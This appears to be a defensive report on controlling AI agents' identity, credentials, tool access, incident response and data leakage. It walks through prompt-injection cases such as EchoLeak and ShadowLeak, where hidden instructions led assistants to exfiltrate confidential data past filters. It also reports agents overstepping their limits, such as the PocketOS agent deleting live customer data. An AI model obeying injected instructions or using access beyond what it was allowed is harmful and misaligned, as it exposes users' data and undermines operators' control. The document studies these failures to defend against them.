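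Of the seven principles that follow, those on evidence and containment are the most useful for mapping existing controls to agents. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that a person can read, and no model should control the evidence about its own behaviour. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells many of the products a company would use to apply these principles, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

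Comparing an agent to an employee helps managers separate ability from authority. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, observes that being brilliant doesn't give an analyst signing rights on the treasury account. Companies can forget this and give an agent more access because it has done good work.

Much of what keeps employees honest has no counterpart for an agent. The risk of dismissal and prison deters clerks from stealing, but an agent faces no equivalent penalty. Vetting also works poorly, because a model with a clean record may behave differently after its next update. If a company runs 300 copies of an agent, a fault in the model affects all of them on the same day, whereas 300 clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

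Monitoring must also change. Insider threat teams look for signs such as logins at 3 am or unusually large downloads, which may be normal for an agent. For agents, NIST suggests watching for unexpected sequences of actions, excessive tool calls and attempts to gain more privileges.

Comparing agents to employees can make matters worse if people take the comparison too literally. A manager may give an agent the same role as an employee, as Amazon's engineers reportedly did with Kiro. But an agent that helps an engineer with one repair needs only a fraction of the engineer's access.

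In other respects an agent is much easier to control than an employee. A company can run it through the same test a thousand times, record everything it reads, and cut off its access without a disciplinary hearing. An insider programme for agents can therefore be stricter than the one for staff, and it should be, because it can't rely on conscience or fear of punishment to deter misconduct.

### When does an authorised action count as an incident?

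According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current incident definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions are in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the main American law on the security of government systems, and in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response.

FISMA counts an event as an incident if it endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or if it violates a law or security policy. The first part suits intruders but fits an agent badly, because the agent may have used a valid credential that the company gave it for that system. The second part can cover the agent's action, but only if the company had a policy against it. A company can therefore make more harmful agent actions count as incidents by stating in its security policy what each agent must not do.

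The definition matters because it determines how staff respond. If they regard a harmful action as a software bug, they may restart the agent and overwrite the evidence, whereas regarding it as a security incident should lead them to preserve the logs, suspend the agent's credentials and consider whom to inform.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, offers a definition that fits agents better. It introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and the policies may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act.

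The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, since nobody should have had to tell the agent that live customer data was off limits. A payment that an agent makes because of hidden text in an invoice would not, because an attacker directed it. That exclusion shouldn't matter much if the company's ordinary incident plan covers attacks. A harder case is an agent that sends 10,000 duplicate refunds because a manager wrote an ambiguous instruction. Nobody attacked it, and it arguably did what it was told. A company should therefore also treat any serious loss caused by an agent as an incident until someone has established why it happened.

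NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that victims remain dangerously exposed. Services Australia, for example, could not begin its own response until OpenAI emailed it, nearly twelve weeks after the breach.

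The general guidance is further behind. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people and listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. Until the update appears, a company can add the October definition to its existing incident plan, along with instructions for disabling an agent and checking its behaviour before returning it to service.

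### Does a completed mapping lower risk?

Mapping risks to existing controls lowers risk only if someone changes a control as a result. For example, if a company finds that no process closes an agent's account when a project ends, it removes a way in for attackers by creating that process, not by merely writing "AC-2" beside the risk.

Much of the demand for mappings comes from people who need evidence that someone has considered the risks. NIST suggests that mapping roles to every outcome in its framework could help an organisation show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity", but warns that this might add unnecessary complexity. Naming a responsible person is useful when a control fails, but it doesn't make the control work.

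People can also make honest mistakes in a mapping. PocketOS might have recorded its Railway token as an example of least privilege, and would have discovered the error only by trying to delete a test volume with that token.

NIST's guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing. For agents, assessors should spend the most time on testing, because documents and staff can describe only what the agent is supposed to do. For a payments agent, a tester could try to exceed the payment limit with the agent's own credential, then plant a hidden instruction in a trial invoice. The tester could also order a stop halfway through a batch and count the payments that still go out. The company should record the date and result of the latest test beside each control in the mapping, and repeat the test when the model changes.

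Even an untested mapping may have legal or commercial value. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases and to be adopted by government buyers and insurers. A company would then have a reason to complete the paperwork even if it improved nothing. An insurer or customer therefore learns more from the test results than from the mapping.

The work also takes time that small companies don't have. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small ones. SP 800-53 contains hundreds of controls, and a company with ten employees could spend months mapping its agents to all of them. It would be safer spending a few days on the eight risks in the table, testing the control for each, and narrowing any credential that failed.

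## How is an agent's access limited from one request to the next?

A company can narrow an agent's credential once, before deployment, or narrow it again for each task. Narrowing it for each task makes a large difference when an agent answers questions about any of an online shop's 400,000 orders but needs only one at a time. If a support clerk asks the agent why order 4812 is late, the shop wants the agent to see only that order, and only until it has answered.

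### One request from start to finish

The clerk signs in through the company's usual login service and opens the customer's support ticket. When the clerk passes the ticket to the agent, ordinary software creates a task token, a signed record of who started the task, which agent is doing it and what the task allows. The signature lets other systems detect any changes to the record. OpenAI recommends this step because it lets the company set the limits before the agent tries to access anything.

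The task token does not open the order database. The agent's harness sends it to an authorisation server, a service that issues credentials, and the server exchanges it for an access token that works for one resource and expires within minutes. The exchange uses OAuth 2.0, a widely deployed standard for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to use OAuth for agents. Their text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. For order 4812, the main fields of the access token would be:

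| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | The program making the request | The support agent |
| sub | The person it acts for | The clerk |
| aud | The system that should accept the token | The order database |
| scope | The kind of action allowed | Read orders |
| exp | When the token stops working | Five minutes after issue |

A scope of "read orders" would still cover all 400,000, so the shop adds a field for the order number.

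The model now produces a request for order 4812. The harness attaches the access token and sends the request to the order database, which consults the policy decision point before returning anything. The policy decision point checks whether the agent is on the company's list, whether the clerk may see this customer's orders, whether the task is still open and concerns this order, and whether the task allows the action. The database then enforces the decision by returning the record or an error. This lets the company keep its rules in one place while each system controls access to its own data.

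The same agent might make several requests while it works on the ticket:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read order 4812 | Allow | All the checks pass |
| Read order 4813 | Refuse | The task concerns a different order |
| Refund order 4812 | Refuse | The task allows only reading |
| Read order 4812 after the clerk closes the ticket | Refuse | The task has ended |

Each decision goes into a log. Kasselman and colleagues want the log to include at least the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. Microsoft would add the agent's role and the scope of its access, and warns that a log of the model's replies alone is useless to an investigator. The log should not contain the access token, because anyone who found a working token there could use it. A shortened fingerprint of the token is enough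 to trace it.

The access token expires five minutes after it is issued, which matters most if someone steals it. If the token leaked at a random moment, a thief could use it for another two and a half minutes on average, and only to read one order. A 90-day key leaked the same way would work for another 45 days on average and let the thief read any order.

The token's short lifetime does not protect against prompt injection, because the harness will keep fetching new tokens for an agent that an attacker has misled. Suppose the delivery notes on order 4812 contain a hidden instruction to look up other customers. The model may well try, but the order number in the token limits its access to that order. The shop therefore has to take the number from the ticket before the model reads any notes. If the model could choose the number after reading them, the attacker could use the notes to make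 it choose another customer's order.

This is easy for an order lookup, because the ticket already has a field for the order. It would be much harder if the clerk asked the agent to find out why deliveries in the north are late. Thousands of orders might be relevant, and somebody would have to decide which ones the task covers. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't explain how to do it.

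### Whose authority does the agent use?

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the clerk's login. Giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity. An agent also uses an employee's credentials when the employee runs it on a laptop under their own account. The agent can then access everything the employee can.

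A company can instead give the agent a powerful account of its own, which it uses no matter who is asking. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers throughout a company and uses company-wide credentials. A developer with no access to a particular code repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it. An ordinary request, without any prompt injection, is therefore enough to make the agent a confused deputy.

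Delegation avoids both problems. The access token names the agent and the clerk separately, and the agent may do only what the agent, the clerk and the task all have permission for:

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means what the sets have in common. Suppose the agent's role lets it read any order and give refunds of up to $50. The clerk can read orders from one region, give refunds of up to $200 and change delivery addresses. For a task that covers reading order 4812, the overlap is reading that order, so the agent can do nothing else. If the clerk later starts a refund task, the agent can refund up to $50, although the clerk could refund more without the agent.

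Goel notes that delegation needs extra systems to manage the tokens and can complicate work when the permissions are narrow. Delegation also depends on the clerk having sensible rights. If every clerk in a shop can read every order, checking the clerk's rights adds very little, and nearly all the restriction on the agent comes from the limit on the task.

Some tasks have no user. For example, an agent that looks for late parcels every night acts on its own authority, which OAuth also supports. No clerk's rights limit such an agent, so its own role should be narrower than that of an agent working for a clerk.

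Customers may also send their own agents, which the shop doesn't control. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the shop may mistake the agent for the customer. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that existing bot detection aims to block automation rather than recognise an agent with a customer's permission, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The coalition wants a standard way to link an agent to the person who authorised it without exposing that person's main credentials. NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

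### How does the agent prove its identity?

An agent with its own identity needs a way to prove that identity. Many developers give the agent an API key, a fixed string that a program sends to a service to gain access. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and replacing the key is awkward once several programs depend on it. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

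One recommended approach is workload identity, which companies already use for other software. (A workload is a running program.) When the agent starts, an identity service gathers facts about it from the platform, such as its machine and software version. If these match the company's rules, the service issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. The agent proves its identity with the certificate's private key, so no administrator has to store a password for it. Under SPIFFE, a widely deployed set of specifications for workload identity, each program has a unique name and its keys are replaced frequently.

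A workload identity is evidence that the expected software is running in the expected place, but not that the model is behaving well. An agent keeps the same certificate after reading a hidden instruction.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unique keys or certificates for each agent. Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable but limit how long its privileges last. If the support agent received a new identity for every ticket, an investigator would struggle to find everything it had done that month.

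### Roles or attributes?

The policy decision point needs rules, and the simplest ones use roles. The shop might create a "support agent" role with the right to read orders. This role is easy to understand and review, but it gives access to every order, and nobody could manage a separate role for each of the 400,000 orders.

Rules can also use attributes, which are facts about the request, such as the order number, the customer's region or the time of day. For example, a rule could let the agent read data only if the order number in the request matches the one in the token and the ticket is still open. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, lets a program request this kind of precise permission instead of a broad scope.

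Microsoft recommends basing roles on small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than on teams or departments. In its example of how a role can become too broad, a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because the first job involves only reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wide permission to make changes because redesigning the role would take longer. No single decision looks reckless, and few teams go back to correct the result.

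Attributes prevent some of this, but they depend on accurate data. If clerks leave tickets open for weeks, requiring an open ticket does little to limit access. Attribute rules are also harder to write correctly than a list of roles. A reasonable compromise is to use the role to set the most the agent may ever do, and attributes to narrow that for each request.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

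Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection attack could make it disclose them. A company can do this with a credential broker, a service that stores secrets and supplies them when needed. For example, the model might output only a tool name and an order number. The harness passes these on, the broker adds the access token on the way to the database, and the reply comes back without it. If an attacker gets the model to repeat everything it has read, the output won't include the token.

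The separation fails if the agent can run commands on a computer where the secrets are stored. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file. Many developers also put secrets in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it. Goel tested this using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a command line. With secrets in its environment and no protection, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Goel reports that light measures substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. In this scenario, those measures meant removing the secrets from the environment.

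A company can't use ten runs of an older model, in a scenario built to show the problem, to estimate how often its own agent would do this. But the remedy is the same whatever the rate. An agent can't read a secret that isn't on its machine, whichever model it uses, so the broker should run on a different machine, or at least under an account that the agent can't reach.

A broker also leaves some risks. NIST warns that agents can ask users for more information in the middle of a task, and that they could ask for a password. Hiding the token prevents theft, but a misled model can still misuse a credential it has never seen by asking the broker for an action that uses it. Limiting the token's scope reduces this misuse.

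For more protection against theft, a company can tie each token to a private key, for example with an OAuth extension called DPoP. A thief who copies the token but not the key then can't use it, whereas an ordinary token works for whoever holds it.

### What if the system checks permission only once?

The Five Eyes agencies' customer-support scenario went wrong partly because the system kept relying on a permission check made at start-up. In the shop, an attacker who took over a similar scheduling component would need a task token from an open ticket, because the policy decision point would refuse any request without one.

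Checking each request also makes changes to access take effect sooner. If the shop withdraws the scheduling component's access at noon, the component's next request fails. A system that checks access only at start-up may keep allowing requests until someone restarts it, which could be months later.

Even with per-request checks, an attacker in the agencies' scenario who took over a component while a ticket was open could still have read that customer's order, and could have moved on to other agents unless the company had separated them.

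The checks make agents slower and less reliable. If each takes 20 milliseconds and a task needs 50 requests, they add one second. If the policy decision point breaks down, every agent that depends on it stops. The shop could let requests through unchecked during a breakdown, but an attacker could then bypass the checks by overloading the policy decision point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners prefer agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when something is uncertain.

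A short-lived token can bring back the same weakness on a smaller scale. The shop's database checks with the policy decision point every time, but many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they rely on a stored decision for the five minutes the token lasts. If the shop dismisses a clerk at 10.00, an agent working for that clerk may be able to read orders until 10.05. That delay hardly matters when the agent is dealing with a late parcel, but it would matter for large payments. A system can close the gap by checking with the authorisation server that each token is still valid, though this adds another delay. The Five Eyes agencies go further and want fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before each privileged action.

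### Which tools may the agent use?

Many agents reach databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software connects to a tool provider's MCP server, which supplies a list of tools with descriptions. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported almost half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The MCP specification treats a protected server as an OAuth resource, so the server can accept access tokens, as the shop's database does.

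The July release removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, the agent's software and the server agreed on some details at the start of a connection and relied on them afterwards. Now every request carries its own details, including the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. A company can put a gateway in front of all its MCP servers and allow or refuse each call there. The header contains only the tool's name, so a gateway that reads nothing else can block refunds but can't distinguish order 4812 from order 4813. The database still has to check access to individual orders.

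An allow list names the tools an agent may use, and the gateway refuses all others. The Five Eyes agencies want the list to specify versions as well as names. They also warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, so the list should identify the publisher too. Shorter lists are safer because agents don't always choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. In another of Goel's tests, the task needed only the tools for reading and writing files, but the agent used the command line in four runs out of ten.

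A company should approve individual actions rather than whole services. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks, even though one connector may offer all of them. The shop could allow its agent to look up an order and leave out the tools that cancel or refund one. A tool that accepts only an order number is easy to limit, whereas one that accepts any database command could read or delete everything, whatever it is called. The shop should give such a tool a read-only database account or leave it out.

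MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive. By default, the protocol treats a tool without labels as one that can make changes and may destroy data. But the labels are only hints, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in March, because a server can label a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. If a company trusts the server, it can use the labels to decide when to ask a user for confirmation. Enforcing a limit takes something else, such as a read-only credential. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server, and about 17% of users have turned it on. An agent with read-only access may still leak what it reads.

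### What happens when a tool changes?

OpenAI advises companies to block any new action that an update adds to a connector until the connector's owner has reviewed it. To detect such changes, the shop's gateway could store a fingerprint of each approved tool's name, description and inputs, and block any tool that no longer matches its fingerprint. The July release of MCP makes this comparison easier because servers now send their tool lists in a consistent order.

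The same release lets an agent's software keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server allows, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The copy saves time but may be out of date. If the shop withdraws a tool, an agent with an old list may still call it, so the server has to refuse the call.

Fingerprints don't reveal a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same. A company that runs the MCP server itself can keep it on a fixed version, but it usually can't do that with a supplier's server, so the remaining protection there is the credential. If the order tool is changed so that it can cancel orders, but its database token only allows it to read order 4812, the database will reject the cancellation.

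This works only if the tool stays within the limits of the agent's token. If it contacts the database through its own powerful service account, the cancellation will succeed, and the tool has become the confused deputy. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against forwarding the agent's token to the next service, because each additional system that handles a token is another place it could be stolen from. The tool should exchange the token for a new one that is valid only for the service it needs.

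One recommendation for a request that passes through many small internal services is a transaction token, which contains the details of a single transaction, such as the amount of a refund. Someone who stole the token from a crash report could not use it to issue a second refund or raise the amount from $20 to $2,000.

### When the task needs more access

Suppose the agent finds that the courier has lost the parcel, and the customer wants a refund. OpenAI advises pausing the task and requesting a new decision rather than quietly widening the agent's access. In OAuth this is called step-up authorisation, where the program returns to the authorisation server to ask for an additional permission. The Five Eyes agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, so the agent could request the permission but not grant it to itself.

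A user's confirmation has to go through the authorisation server too. If the clerk clicks "allow" in the agent's own window, the database has only the agent's word for it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the authorisation server to turn the click into a new grant, which other systems can verify. (How often to ask a person, and about what, is a separate problem.)

An agent can accumulate access over a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation says that under the July release of MCP, an agent's software should keep the permissions it has already requested when it asks for more. The user then doesn't have to approve the same thing twice, but after several steps the agent may hold far more access than its current step requires. Microsoft advises automatically returning the agent to a minimal role when the work that needed extra privilege is finished. The shop could follow both recommendations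 by treating the refund as a separate task, with its own token that expires once the refund has gone through.

Long tasks may also use refresh tokens, which let software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token usually lasts much longer than an access token, so anyone who steals one can get around the five-minute limit. The credential broker should hold the refresh token, not the agent.

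### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because neither accomplishes the other. For example, the shop might also let the agent change delivery addresses. At 10.00 the agent misreads a request and sends the courier's system a batch of 200 wrong changes, with a token that is valid until 10.05. An administrator shuts the agent down at 10.02, but the courier's system continues to process the changes because it already has the batch and the token is still valid.

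If the administrator had revoked the token and left the agent running, any system that checked for revocation would have rejected new requests with that token. The courier's system might still have finished the batch it had already accepted. The agent could also have used its other credentials or asked the broker for a new one.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the agent | New requests from the agent | Jobs that other systems have accepted; use of tokens already passed on |
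| Block the broker from issuing credentials | New and renewed access | Use of tokens already issued |
| Revoke existing tokens | Requests to systems that check for revocation | Requests to systems that check only signature and expiry; jobs in progress |
| Cancel queued jobs | Changes not yet made | Nothing new, but someone must reverse the changes already made |

The administrator therefore needs all four, preferably triggered by one button. The systems that accept the agent's tokens must also be notified of the revocation. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has a specification for sending such notices between systems, the Shared Signals Framework. Kasselman and colleagues require a system that receives a notice to stop relying on any permission it has stored.

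OpenAI recommends revoking only as much of an agent's access as is needed to contain the problem. With a separate token for each task, a shop can revoke an agent's permission to change addresses while the agent keeps answering questions about parcels. If 30 agents share one key, the shop has to cut off all of them or none. Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation slow and incomplete, which could tempt an administrator to delay it.

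Microsoft also advises companies to rehearse all this, including disabling the agent's identity and undoing its changes. A good rehearsal would measure the time between the order to stop and the last request that any system accepts from the agent. If tokens last five minutes and one system never checks for revocation, the shop can't promise to stop the agent in less than five minutes. It can shorten the tokens' lifetime or make that system check for revocation, whichever is cheaper.

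### Which parts are established standards?

A company could build most of the order lookup from published standards, but the standards designed for longer chains of software, and for agents in particular, are mostly drafts.

| Part | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, including token exchange | Issue limited access tokens and exchange them for narrower ones | Published IETF standards |
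| Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP | Request precise permissions; tie a token to a key | Published IETF standards |
| SPIFFE | Give running programs an identity and short-lived keys | Established and widely deployed; developed outside the IETF |
| WIMSE | Extend workload identity across different systems | IETF drafts |
| Transaction tokens | Carry the limits of one transaction through several services | IETF draft |
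| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Combine these parts for agents | IETF draft, adopted by a working group |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Demonstrate the standards in practice | Collecting comments |

The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September 2026 a version under the group's own name had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which it can still change or abandon. The original authors work for six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon's AWS and the identity firms Okta and Ping Identity. Some of these companies would benefit if agents needed more identity management, but the draft mostly explains how to use existing standards and proposes no new protocol.

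NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST published the proposal on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference notice, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project is run by the NCCoE, NIST's centre for practical security projects. In November its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE had released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description. NIST has also published IR 8587, a draft report on managing tokens, which is relevant to agents and other software.

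MCP is moving faster than either body. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July release as a hardening pass that turned lessons from earlier confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. For example, if an authorisation server identifies itself in a reply, an agent's software must now check that identity before exchanging the code in the reply for a token. Without this check, software that uses several authorisation servers can send one server's code to another. The release also adopts a new method of identifying client software as its standard, although the IETF specification for that method is still a draft.

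The task token is the least settled part. OpenAI describes what it should contain, and transaction tokens may eventually serve some of the same purposes, but no published standard defines how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. A company that wants this control today must write those rules itself or buy a product that has its own. Keeping the rules in the authorisation server and the policy decision point would be wise, so that a later standard doesn't require changes to every agent and database.

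## How is sensitive data protected once an agent may read it?

An agent can leak sensitive data even when its read permissions are correct. Suppose Ana, an account manager, has an email assistant that can read her inbox, search the company files she may open, and send messages. A stranger sends her an email with hidden text telling the assistant to find this year's contract prices and send them to an outside address. If this prompt injection works, the assistant reads the email, opens a file containing the prices and sends them out. Its permissions allow all three actions, so a system that checks each request separately could approve them.

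Willison (2025), a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious content and a way to get data out. Access limits alone often don't prevent it. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and found that most involved a failure to control where information flowed, while fewer than half involved a failure of least privilege.

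### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The security startup Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as it would load a picture, and this sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

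Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so its permissions were correct in that sense. It also couldn't send email by itself, so a security team that listed Copilot's tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, another for outside links, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The attack got past all three. It got past the list because a Microsoft service on it would forward the request.

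*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, then found related problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a leak can happen in a widely used product, but not evidence of how often criminals manage one. Ratings of its severity also differ, with Microsoft scoring it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

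In June 2026, after the repair, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another Copilot flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Customers can't repair Copilot themselves, so their own defences have to limit what an undiscovered flaw can expose.

### Reducing what the agent can read

A company can protect its data most easily before it connects the agent. It first classifies the data, for instance as public, internal, confidential or restricted, and then removes access that people don't need. Suppose Ana can open 60,000 files but uses only a few thousand. The rest include a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company by mistake. Ana would probably never have come across it, but an assistant that searches every file she can open can find it in seconds. If a clean-up leaves Ana with 5,000 files, a misled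 assistant has 92% fewer files to leak.

Even with classification, the agent can still read whatever Ana needs, which may well include the most valuable files. Labels are also often wrong or missing in a large archive. A company can keep unlabelled folders out of the agent's search until someone has checked them.

The next defence is to filter search results by the user's access rights. The search system should do this before any text reaches the model, because a model that has read a document may disclose it even when instructed not to. Without this filter, an assistant with company-wide access could answer Ana's questions from personnel files she isn't allowed to read.

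Such filters often rely on a copy of the permissions. If the search system updates its copy every night, someone who loses access to a project at 9 am can still get answers about it from the assistant until that night's update. In a group chat, everyone sees the answer, so the assistant should search only files that all the members may open.

Permission filtering keeps colleagues from seeing data they aren't authorised to read, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the files that Copilot could disclose.

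A company can also withhold individual fields. Ana's assistant needs a customer's name and order to answer a complaint, but not their bank account number, so the database tool can leave the number out. If the assistant has to arrange a refund, the tool can supply a placeholder such as ACCOUNT-1, and software outside the model can replace it with the real number before the request reaches the payment system. That software must fill in the placeholder only for payments. If it also did so for outgoing email, an attacker could get the number by having the assistant send them a message containing "ACCOUNT-1".

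Masking works well for database fields but badly for free text, because a customer may have typed the same account number into a complaint. Removing names may not be enough if a job title and an office location together identify the person.

### Controlling what gets out

Another approach is to give reading and sending to separate agents. One agent reads Ana's mail but cannot contact anyone, while a second sends messages but never opens the inbox. This fails if the first agent passes a written summary to the second, because the attacker's instructions can survive in the summary. Adithyan RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, argues that such a handover in effect lets an unauthenticated outsider influence the system that the second agent can change.

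The handover is safer if it has only fixed fields, such as a date, an order number and one of five types of request. Software can reject anything else, which leaves an attacker little room to insert an instruction. The attacker can still supply a false date, and the sending agent can't handle a request that doesn't fit these fields.

Egress control limits where data may go, whichever agent sends it. According to OpenAI, a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records is incomplete unless the system running the agent also limits where the data can go. For Ana's assistant, the company could block outside recipients by default, stop the assistant's answers from loading remote images, and prevent it from visiting web addresses it has composed itself. The last measure matters because an agent can put stolen data in a web address and send it out while appearing only to read a page.

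An agent limited to a list of approved sites can still leak data through the services on that list. The EchoLeak attack relayed data through an approved Microsoft service, and an attacker with an account on an approved file-sharing site could receive documents there directly.

The company also has to know which computer sends the request. ShadowLeak, another flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and visit an attacker's web address containing what it found. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request came from the provider's servers, so the company's own browser and device monitoring could miss it. A firewall in the company's office would not have stopped it either. A company using an agent like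 this should have egress controls on the provider's platform or leave the mailbox disconnected. The provider fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

Data loss prevention software checks outgoing messages and files for sensitive content, such as card numbers or documents labelled "confidential". It is worth having because it catches ordinary mistakes by staff and agents. It can recognise card numbers by their format, but may miss a sentence revealing that one customer pays 14% less than another. A misled agent could also get data past the software by translating or encoding it. Goel describes output filtering as easy to add, but points out that it treats the symptoms of a leak and misses data that escapes through changes to other systems.

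A language model can look for leaks that are hard to describe as a pattern. *Environment Steering* (2026), which presents a system for controlling agents' data flows, used one to spot API keys in code that an agent was about to save. But text written by an attacker may mislead this model as well as the agent, so it should only supplement the fixed rules.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

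- A: it can process untrustworthy content.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's "way out" because it also covers harmful changes inside the company.

Ana's assistant has all three properties. Meta works through a similar email assistant, and its options would affect Ana's like this:

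| Property removed | How the assistant works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A trusted colleague may forward the attacker's email |
| B | It works in a test mailbox without private data | Almost nothing can leak, but it can't help with Ana's real mail |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or Ana approves each message | Ana may approve without reading, or a trusted recipient may get the wrong file |

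For most office work, the best choice is to restrict property C, because Ana needs to hear from new customers and an email assistant is useless without access to her email. The company has to restrict every way data can leave, including the automatic loading of pictures, which gave Copilot property C even though it had no tool for sending email.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, Ana's assistant could research a customer on the web with no access to company files, then permanently lose its internet connection before opening the contract. A malicious web page it read earlier might still distort its summary of the contract, but the assistant couldn't send the contract anywhere.

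Meta supports the rule with examples rather than measurements. The rule is useful because a manager can apply it in a few minutes without estimating how likely an attack is. But it offers little protection against an agent's mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. A coding agent that reads only trusted material and can change production systems satisfies the rule, yet it could still delete a database, as PocketOS's agent did.

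The assistant's memory is another gap in the rule. If the assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a note about it, the note may carry any hidden instructions into a Tuesday session that supposedly contains no untrusted content. A company that relies on the rule should therefore treat such notes as untrusted too.

### Tracking where data came from

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session because it assumes that any untrusted text may have influenced everything the agent does afterwards. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data and checks the labels when the agent tries to use that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records whether it is public or secret, or who may read it.

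Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If the assistant combines a trusted price list with a stranger's email, the result is untrusted. The permitted readers are those whom both sources have in common:

readers(summary) = readers(price list) ∩ readers(email)

Suppose an assistant summarises a price list that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read and an email that Ana, Chloe and a supplier may read. Only Ana and Chloe, who may read both, may then read the summary. The system would refuse to send it to the supplier, whether an attacker had misled the assistant or the assistant had made a mistake.

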